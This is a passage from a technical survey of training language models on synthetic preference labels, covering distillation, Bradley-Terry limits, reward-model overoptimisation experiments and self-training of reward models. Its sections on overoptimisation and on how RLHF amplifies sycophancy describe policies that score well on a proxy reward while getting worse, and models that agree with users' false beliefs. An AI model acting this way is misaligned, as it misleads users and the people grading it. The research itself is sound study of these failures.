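At τ = 1, the soft labels are 0.73 for B beating A, 0.73 for C beating B, and 0.88 for C beating A. Multiplying each response's reference probability by e raised to its score gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing these by their sum, 2.793, gives the trained policy's probabilities, about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The implied rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original scores minus 1.03, so training has recovered r_φ up to a constant.

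The next table compares this policy with some alternatives. The last two columns show the average reward of a response from each policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Labelling reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.300 |
| Soft labels, τ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.322 |
| Soft labels, τ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.292 |
| Soft labels, τ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.163 |
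| Hard labels, trained to the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.538 |

At τ = 1, the labelling reward nearly doubles, from 0.70 to 1.35, while the true reward falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292. Someone grading the policy with r_φ would report a large improvement. Optimising the true reward with the same β would have raised it to 0.54. Training did exactly what the theory predicts, so the whole shortfall comes from the reward used to produce the labels.

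Softer labels give a higher true reward here. At τ = 2, the policy still moves probability from A to B, which helps, and moves less to C. But even the best temperature, about 2.2, only raises the true reward to 0.322, because every policy in this family favours C over B more than the reference policy does. Training on hard labels eventually moves all the probability to C, and the true reward falls to zero.

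### Distilling rewards and preferences

If a developer has the scores, the labels are an unnecessary step. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the score gaps directly, by minimising the squared difference

(Δ − m)².

Fisch and colleagues call this reward distillation. As with soft labels, the loss is lowest at m = Δ. Overshooting raises the loss, so even a large gap doesn't push m past Δ. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, so the data don't need to record a winner. They prove that if the pairs cover all responses, the resulting policy is the best one for the reward, for any positive β. The reward only has to be finite, and preferences don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

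*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a different argument for soft labels. It treats a reward model as a preference simulator, from which one could draw a winner for any pair of responses. Drawing winners adds randomness that can hinder training, and the simulator's probabilities are already available, so its method, preference distillation, uses the expected preference instead. It minimises the KL divergence between the reward model's win probability and the policy's.

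The original form of preference distillation leaves π_ref out of the policy's implied reward and adds a separate penalty for moving away from π_ref. Without that penalty, the method would converge to a policy proportional to exp(r_φ/γ), where γ plays the role of β. In the three-response example with γ = 1, this would give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, because the reference policy's preference for A no longer affects the result. Kim and colleagues use a version that puts π_ref back into the implied reward, which recovers the tilted distribution derived above.

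*C2-DPO* shows that Fisch and colleagues' method and RPO, from the Nemotron-4 developers, both follow from soft labels based on each response's score. The first combines these labels with a squared loss, and the second with the cross-entropy loss used above. The two losses have the same best policy when the policy can match every gap. When it can't, they distribute the errors differently. Squared loss penalises a one-point error equally at every gap, while cross-entropy penalises it less when the winner is already clear. Raising the gap from 5 to 6 hardly changes the win probability, but raising it from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.5 to 0.73.

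Distillation also depends on how the reward model was trained. A model fitted to hard labels has no finite best solution either, and its scores are finite only because its developers stopped or regularised its training. Fisch and colleagues argue that this problem is easier to control in an explicit reward model than in a policy. To test this, they relabelled pairs of summaries of online posts with an "oracle" reward model, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent. For each set, they fitted a new reward model and distilled it. They graded the policies with the oracle, whose scores the experiment defined as the truth. Distillation did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, particularly in a pessimistic version that allows for uncertainty about the reward model.

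In *Beyond RLHF*, GPT-4 preferred a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time when the model was trained with preference distillation, 83 per cent with REBEL, an earlier squared-loss method, and 56 per cent with DPO. The small difference between the distillation methods suggests that the choice of loss matters little. The large difference from DPO is harder to interpret, because DPO had no separate reward model to learn from. On general chat, the ranking depended on the benchmark. Preference distillation scored 54.5 per cent to DPO's 44.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, but 41.9 to DPO's 45.1 on Arena Hard.

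### How quickly distillation recovers the reward

Exact score gaps contain no sampling noise, so a learner should need fewer of them than sampled labels. Kim and colleagues prove this for distillation with on-policy sampling. With n pairs per round, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for DPO on sampled labels. A hundred times as many pairs cuts the error to a hundredth instead of a tenth. *Beyond RLHF* also proves a 1/n rate, but for KL divergence, which behaves roughly like the square of the error in Kim and colleagues' theorem. Its result therefore corresponds to the 1/√n rate.

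The gain can be even larger if rewards are a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, because learning the weights from exact gaps is like solving linear equations. Once there are enough independent equations, the weights are known exactly and more data add nothing. In the general case, the faster rate requires a policy class that can represent the reward model's scores exactly. Without that, Kim and colleagues expect the 1/√n rate to return.

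The theorem also bounds the policy's error by the largest of three terms. One shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and another as the number of rounds grows. The third, ε_RM, is the reward model's average error on responses from the ideal policy, and it doesn't shrink with either. Noiseless labels let the policy match r_φ sooner, but the error in r_φ remains.

Kim and colleagues' chat experiment did not show a clear practical advantage for soft labels. Preference distillation reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.0 per cent after three on-policy rounds, about 1 point below DPO, and 36.5 per cent off-policy, about 5 points below. A benchmark win rate also depends on how good the reward model is and how strongly the policy optimises it, so a method that recovers r_φ more efficiently will not necessarily score higher.

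### What a million labels can tell a learner

The term ε_RM reflects the earlier point that labels from r_φ add no information about what people prefer. This follows from the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

In the example, a million sampled labels comparing responses B and C would show C winning about 73.1 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. A learner could then estimate the score gap as 1 point, give or take 0.002. The true gap is −1, so this very precise estimate is wrong by 2 points. Twenty comparisons by people whose choices follow r* would probably reveal the error, since C would win about 5 of them instead of about 15. A single soft label contains all the information about the pair that the million sampled labels could provide.

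In the parametric bootstrap, statisticians deliberately draw data from a fitted model. They fit a model to real data, generate many artificial datasets of the same size from it, refit the model to each one, and use the spread of the results to estimate the uncertainty of the original fit. Suppose one response beat another in 73 of 100 human comparisons, so the fitted model scores it one point higher. Refitting to artificial sets of 100 labels would give gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.23 points, which is a reasonable estimate of the uncertainty from having only 100 human comparisons.

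Synthetic preference data are generated the same way but used for a different purpose. It would be a mistake to pool 10,000 artificial sets into one set of a million and conclude that the gap is known to within 0.002 points, because the artificial data contain no new information about people. A developer who counts synthetic labels as additional preference evidence makes the same mistake. The bootstrap also assumes that the model has the right form. If annotators share a bias, or if r_φ extrapolates badly to a new kind of response, the artificial datasets reproduce the error and their spread does not reveal it.

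Synthetic labels can still improve a policy. A reward model may recognise good responses that the policy rarely writes, and labels are one way to transfer that ability. *Beyond RLHF* similarly argues that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so a good reward model may be easier to learn than a good policy. It also proves a better guarantee when the response pairs used for distillation come from a stronger base model than the one that generated the responses humans compared. The extra pairs help the policy make fuller use of the human evidence already in r_φ, but they don't add new human evidence.

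### What the Bradley-Terry form erases

Labels generated from a reward model cannot represent some human preferences, even if the original dataset is unlimited. The model gives each response a single score, and the Bradley-Terry formula calculates every win probability from those scores. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time, though people may prefer A to C at a different rate.

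*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best Bradley-Terry fit preserves each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the compared responses. The slope of the loss with respect to a response's score is proportional to the difference between its predicted and actual average win rates, so the two are equal at the minimum. The individual win rates behind those averages can still be badly wrong.

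Suppose people rank three new responses, D, E and F. One third ranks them D > E > F, another third E > F > D, and the last third F > D > E. Two thirds of people then prefer D to E, two thirds prefer E to F, and two thirds prefer F to D. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The table shows the win rates that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from unlimited data.

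| Comparison | People | Fit when all three are equally common | Fit when D is twice as common as E or F |
|---|---|---|---|
| D beats E | 67% | 50% | 54% |
| E beats F | 67% | 50% | 42% |
| F beats D | 67% | 50% | 54% |

When the responses are equally common, each has an average win rate of one half, so the model gives them equal scores and the cycle disappears. When D is more common, F's score rises because it wins many comparisons with D, and E's score falls because it loses many. The model now predicts that F beats E, although two thirds of people still prefer E. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the mix of responses compared whenever Bradley-Terry cannot represent the preferences exactly.

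A different formula linking scores to probabilities would not help with cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that, of any two responses, the one a majority prefers has the higher reward. If there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. For three responses, they found cycles in about 6 per cent of randomly chosen ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings. With at least three annotators who rank responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

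That last result assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a distribution in which no response is overwhelmingly favoured. Cycles should be rarer where most people agree that one answer is correct and another is nonsense. A single cycle among thousands of responses also leaves most comparisons intact. The loss is probably most serious for questions of taste or opinion, on which groups of people differ systematically.

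Synthetic labels make this loss hard to notice. With enough human comparisons, one can look for preference cycles or check whether the win rates fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Sampled and soft labels from r_φ pass both tests, up to sampling noise, because they are generated from that formula. The labels also don't show what mix of responses the original annotators compared, even though that mix may have determined which response r_φ prefers.

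A pairwise judge used as the labeller reads both responses together, so it can represent a cycle and record it in its soft labels. But DPO then fits a policy whose implied reward is again a single number per response, so the cycle is lost during policy training instead. The policy's implied rewards also depend on which pairs the synthetic dataset contains, just as the Bradley-Terry fit in the table depended on how common D was.

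## What happens to the labelling model's errors when a policy is optimised

One can split the score that a labelling reward gives a response into the true reward and an error:

r_φ(x,y) = r*(x,y) + e(x,y).

An error shared by every response to a prompt cancels in the score gap, which is

Δ = [r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)] + [e(x,y₁) − e(x,y₂)],

and the second bracket does the damage. In the earlier three-response example, e was 2 for C alone, enough to put C ahead of the better response B.

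### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that repeat

Human annotators make mistakes too, but many of these are harmless across a large number of labels. Suppose careful annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ 73 per cent of the time, and each annotator also has an independent 10 per cent chance of pressing the wrong button. Then y₁ wins about 68 per cent of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them estimates the reward gap as 0.78 instead of 1. The better response still scores higher, and with enough annotators the random variation averages out.

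Labelling errors that consistently favour one kind of response don't average out, however many labels the developer buys. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider annotators whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from people in that state, and the state raises the probability of choosing y₁ by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for y₁ moves from 50 to 53 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and there is little direct evidence about stress among people who rank responses, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

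Their paper also shows that if annotators come in groups of n and their judgements within a group have correlation ρ, the labels carry as much information as a set of independent labels 1 + (n − 1)ρ times smaller. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are worth about 48 independent ones. A labelling model is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1, because it gives a response the same score every time. It also repeats its errors across pairs, so if it overrates confident answers, it does so for thousands of prompts.

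Some of these fixed errors begin as chance results in the human data. Under Bradley-Terry, a response that is one point worse than its rival still wins about 27 per cent of comparisons. If a human dataset contains only one comparison involving that kind of response, there are no others to offset an unlucky result. A reward model can learn the wrong preference and then repeat it in every synthetic label it produces for similar responses.

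Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways that chance errors in preference labels can harm a policy trained directly on them. Training can make a poor response more likely because it won a comparison by luck, or make a good response less likely because it lost one by luck. The paper constructs cases with three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In one, the data cover the best response well, yet DPO and two of its variants lose more than 0.15 in true reward with a probability of at least 10 per cent. In another, training worsens a starting policy that was already the best available. Both failures can occur while the policy stays close to where it started.

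### Selecting on a noisy score

Optimisation amplifies the labelling model's errors because it favours high-scoring responses, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. The simplest case to analyse is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the relevant formula. Let true quality have mean μ and variance V, and let the error be independent of quality, with mean zero and variance W. If both follow normal distributions, a response with score s has an expected true quality of

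μ + (s − μ) × V/(V + W).

The fraction V/(V + W) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. When V and W are equal, the formula follows from symmetry, because quality and error are interchangeable and each accounts on average for half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean.

The table applies this to the case in which quality and error are both standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.

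| Responses sampled | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner | True quality if scores had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.50, but its true quality is only about 1.25. Treating the score as quality overstates the gain by a factor of two, and the gap between them grows with the number of responses sampled. Because of the noise in the score, it also takes about 100 responses to find one as good as the one a perfect score would pick from 16.

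But the third column never falls, because under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality. Selecting harder therefore always helps, though less than it appears to. Gao and colleagues prove that the same formula holds approximately if the error has some other distribution confined to a narrow range. If true reward falls as optimisation continues, something else must be wrong with the score.

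One possibility is that very large errors are too common. Suppose, in the same example, that one response in 1,000 receives 20 extra points for a reason unrelated to its quality. A set of 16 samples rarely includes such a response, so the winner's average quality is still 1.23. With 100 samples, it is 1.61. With 1,000 samples, at least one flawed response appears 63 per cent of the time, and a flawed response then wins, so the winner's average quality drops to 0.97.

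Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's error has a light tail, meaning that large errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy's true utility grow without limit. They also prove that if the tail is heavy, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. They measured existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warn that future rewards may differ.

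Alternatively, the error may depend on the kind of response. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn to keep raising scores for length well past the point where it helps readers. Optimisation then favours these overrated answers, and the error grows as the policy moves towards them. This kind of error seems the likelier cause of the declines that researchers have measured.

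### Errors from a second reward model

Someone with a synthetic dataset may fit a new reward model to it and optimise that one. The new model, r_ψ, makes its own mistakes in copying the labelling reward, so

r_ψ(x,y) = r*(x,y) + e(x,y) + e′(x,y).

If quality and the two errors are independent standard normals, only a third of the variation in r_ψ reflects quality. The best of 16 responses then scores 3.06 on r_ψ, 2.04 on r_φ and 1.02 on the true reward. Grading with r_φ removes the overstatement caused by the copying error e′ but still gives twice the real gain, so it is not an independent check, even though the selection never used r_φ directly.

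The two models' errors may be correlated. If both tend to overrate the same responses, and the correlation between e and e′ is 0.5, the winner's true quality falls to 0.88. The second model may also fail to learn some of the first model's quirks, in which case the errors partly cancel.

DPO skips the second reward model but still has the second error. The policy's implied rewards are estimated from a finite set of labels, so they have their own copying error. Repeated rounds of labelling and training can add more of it.

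### The gold and proxy experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the standard experiment on this problem at OpenAI in 2022. Measuring the decline in response quality with human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

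Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth for validation. They used hard labels, and also tried sampled labels, which gave noisier results. Hard labels left the proxies' scores on the wrong scale, so after the experiments the team rescaled each proxy to fit a validation set of soft labels. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

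They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. To put both on one axis, they measured how far the policy had moved as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score R followed two different curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
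- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the proxy scores keep rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β) and has a height of α²/(4β), so doubling β halves the best gold score. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data and did not derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

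Gao and colleagues use the distinction above to interpret the two constants. They think ordinary selection on noise lowers α, which makes the gains slower than the proxy score would indicate. They attribute most of β, and so the eventual fall, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

Larger proxies did better. With the data held constant, both best-of-n constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β fell, so the policy could be optimised further against a larger proxy before the gold score began to fall.

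More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. This is consistent with the limit being information about the gold reward rather than the amount of training.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

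The KL penalty result is the most awkward for standard practice, because developers use the penalty partly to prevent this kind of decline. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL, but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. KL was also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

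The experiment's curves average over prompts such as "What is full of holes but still holds water?" For this prompt, the best of 10 responses according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55, so the gold model also rated a wrong answer above the right one.

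That last detail matters for synthetic labels because the experiment can be read in two ways. If the gold reward stands for people's preferences and the proxy for r_φ, the experiment models ordinary training and shows how r* can fall while r_φ rises. Read literally, the gold model is a labelling reward and the proxies are copies fitted to its labels, so the experiment measures only the copying error e′ and does not measure the gold model's own errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

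The decline was visible only because the gold and proxy rewards came from different models. If Gao and colleagues had graded with the proxy, the same policies would have appeared to improve throughout.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for the best achievable gain. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K from the starting policy in KL, the gain in true reward is at most

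σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt.

The first limit, σ√(2K), is the most that any policy can gain within the KL budget, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and no method can do better than picking the best of those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

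So the useful KL budget grows with log M, and doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.69 nats more KL. Beyond that budget, the bound predicts a plateau. It does not predict a fall, which again requires a reward model that is wrong in a more specific way.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold and proxy experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the peak gold score over best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when labels were hard, and fitted far better than a straight line or a square root. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy it was impossible to tell from the data which of the two was better.

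Aouad and colleagues also tried sampled labels, 33.6 per cent of which disagreed with the hard ones, and saw the same slow growth with slightly more scatter. This fits the contrast drawn earlier, because the random draws in sampled labels are independent and average out. All of these peaks are somewhat optimistic because the team found them by consulting the gold model, which a developer who only has the proxy can't do.

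### Overoptimisation in DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate proxy whose score can rise faster than true quality, so it was unclear whether it would show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO, IPO and a third variant, SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

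For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, the best results often came after a quarter of the training data, and training on the remaining three quarters made the model worse. The smallest model declined almost at once. IPO, which has a finite target gap, declined the least, and showed little or no decline at the largest model size.

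Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted them about as well, so the result is not strong evidence for Gao and colleagues' formula in particular.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a developer could spot the problem from training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relation to the loss or to how accurately the implied rewards picked the preferred response. Falling probabilities for the chosen responses were no clear warning either, because win rates improved at first as these probabilities fell and dropped only later. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline, so excess length was not the only problem.

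Their explanation is that preference pairs barely constrain the probability of responses outside the dataset, a weakness described earlier. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Reinforcement learning against r_φ would score such sequences, accurately or not, but DPO on a fixed synthetic dataset never does.

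Later work tries to repair this with pessimism, which means giving the policy less credit for responses on which the data provide little information. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to do this because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref. Its method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If training makes a response 500 times as likely, its implied reward at β = 0.1 is about 0.6 under DPO and about 51 under χPO, so such a change requires far stronger evidence under χPO.

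Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. For methods without pessimism, that amount typically depends on coverage of the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The proof assumes that the response pairs come from the reference policy. Rashidinejad and Tian show that χPO can fail when the pairs come from elsewhere, as in most public datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes the need to know the source of the pairs by training an ensemble of policies and combining them pessimistically.

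These guarantees are relative to the reward that the labels follow. If the labels come from r_φ, pessimism protects against e′, the error in learning r_φ from limited pairs, but not against e. When r_φ confidently overrates a common type of response, the data cover that type well, so a pessimistic learner applies little penalty to it.

### When a bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a particular error more common. Sycophancy in their sense is agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose that, for some prompt, a fraction p of the reference policy's responses agree with the user and the rest correct the mistake. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. For the best policy under reward r, the share of agreeing responses changes by

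p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all responses. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

With a strong KL penalty, this depends only on which group has the higher average reward. For example, suppose 20 per cent of responses agree with the mistake and each scores half a point more than every correction. Optimisation raises the share that agree to 29 per cent at β = 1 and to 65 per cent at β = 0.25. If only 0.1 per cent agreed at the start, the share would still be below 1 per cent at β = 0.25. The increase is small because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the policy almost never agrees with the mistake.

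With a weaker penalty, the highest scores in each group matter more than the averages, which can reverse the change in the share of agreement. Suppose half of the responses agree and score 1. The other half are corrections, of which nine tenths score 0 and one tenth score 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and at β = 10 its share rises slightly, to 51 per cent. At β = 1, its share falls to 15 per cent. A test run with little optimisation can therefore show agreement rising when further optimisation would reduce it. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, but weights responses by rank instead of by exp(r/β).

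Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses to the people who provided the comparisons. If those people's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the average gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer agreement. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if nine tenths of agreeing responses beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and the other tenth do so only 1 per cent of the time, agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall. Its average reward is still about 0.09 lower, because the strong preference for correction in that tenth outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the rest.

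Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The three models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

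They then applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with n on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses, some relation between its preference for agreement and the change in sycophancy was almost guaranteed. The test does show that a gap measured on scripted responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

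The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less certain. The instruction to agree may also have made the responses warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have been responding to that. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. At least one of their prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, and agreeing with the user about that is hardly an error.

Even a slight bias among annotators can matter once a reward model produces the labels. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, annotators moved from 50 to 53 per cent in favour of one kind of response, which a Bradley-Terry model represents as a gap of 0.12 points. Training on soft labels with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that response by about 3.3. With hard labels, the favoured response wins every comparison between otherwise equal answers in the synthetic data, even though annotators preferred it only 53 per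 cent of the time.

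## Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Developers often label and train more than once, so a labelling error can pass from one round to the next. The error's effect depends on which model they update. Some methods retrain the reward model on pairs it has labelled. Others keep the reward model fixed and retrain the policy, which generates the pairs for each new round.

### Retraining a reward model on its own labels

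*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) labels the best and worst of N responses and adds these pairs to the reward model's training data.

1. Fit a base model to half of the human comparisons in a dataset. It reads two responses together and estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. Take the prompts from the other half, ignore the human labels, and sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting policy.
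3. Find the best and worst responses with a knockout tournament. It starts with 32 random pairs, after which winners meet winners and losers meet losers until one of each remains.
4. Record the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected.
5. Train a new reward model, which scores one response at a time, on equal parts human and synthetic pairs.

The next table shows results for summaries of online posts, along with two controls. The first control labels two random samples, and the second pairs the best response with a random one. The last column shows how often the response that the reward model scored highest out of 64 beat a single response from the starting policy. The judge was a separate preference model fitted to held-out human comparisons.

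| Training data | Agreement with held-out human choices | Win rate of the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Same, plus two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Across their datasets, Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N raised accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points, while doubling the human data typically adds about 1 point. They conclude that synthetic pairs help at least as much as a similar number of human ones. The comparison somewhat favours the synthetic pairs, because they contain the policy's own responses and most of the human pairs don't. Comparing them with human labels on the policy's own responses would have been a harder test.

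### Where the gain comes from

Since the labels contain no new evidence about people, any gain must come from better using the human comparisons the base model was trained on. This could happen in several ways.

One possible explanation is smoothing. A model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons picks up chance patterns in the data, and a successor trained on many of its predictions may learn the broad pattern without them. But a successor flexible enough to copy the base model exactly would copy the chance patterns too. The most direct test is the control with two random samples. Accuracy fell slightly in that control, so smoothing alone was not enough to improve accuracy in this experiment.

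Another explanation is that the best and worst of 64 responses are easy to tell apart. Suppose again that quality and scoring error are independent and vary equally. The higher-scoring of two random responses is then truly better 75 per cent of the time. This rises to about 89 per cent for the highest and lowest of four responses, and to over 99 per cent for the highest and lowest of 64. Pace and colleagues likewise found that as N grew, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often and the retrained reward model improved. Keeping only the pairs on which the base model was most confident helped further.

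Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's win probability is never wrong by more than ε, the probability that the label is correct approaches at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. For ε = 0.1, this is 80 per cent. The proof assumes that there is some pair of responses on which people would agree unanimously. It also assumes that the error is small for every possible pair, which rules out the rare, greatly overrated responses that are more likely to be chosen as winners as N grows. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but saw no sign of it up to N = 64.

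Label accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. The best of 64 responses should beat a random one more reliably than one random response beats another, yet adding these best-versus-random pairs gave the lowest agreement with human choices in the table. Adding them did help the reward model pick better responses, which suggests a third explanation, coverage. The policy's own responses were orders of magnitude more probable under the policy than the responses in the human dataset. Training on the policy's responses improves the reward model on the text it will have to score, even if it gets worse on other text.

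Repeating the procedure strengthens the case for coverage. Pace and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning, sampled new responses from it, and used the latest reward model to label the next set of pairs. Over these rounds, the reward model lost some of its gain in accuracy on the human comparisons, but the responses it ranked highest out of 64 kept getting better. Coverage alone was not enough, since pairs of random samples also came from the policy and did not help. The gains seem to need both responses from the policy and a large gap between them.

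Part of the gain may also come from the design of the base model, which reads both responses together. It was more accurate than a model that scores them separately, with 72.5 per cent agreement on summaries. The retrained reward model also reached 72.5 per cent, so the synthetic pairs may largely have transferred the base model's accuracy into a form that reinforcement learning can use.

### Confidence filters and human checks

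Self-training can go wrong when early mistakes become training data for later rounds. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) try to limit this in a reward model that writes an explanation before its verdict. They first trained a separate model to explain known verdicts, using 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback. This model then added explanations to a million comparisons that already had labels, and they trained the reward model on these explained comparisons.

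Three rounds of self-training followed, each starting with 750,000 unlabelled pairs. The reward model judged each pair several times, and the majority verdict became the label. The explaining model then supplied a reason. Wang and colleagues discarded malformed examples and kept the 500,000 with the most confident verdicts. Results were worse when they kept 300,000, apparently because there was too little data, or 700,000, which included more doubtful labels. Finally, they trained the reward model once more on the human-annotated comparisons.

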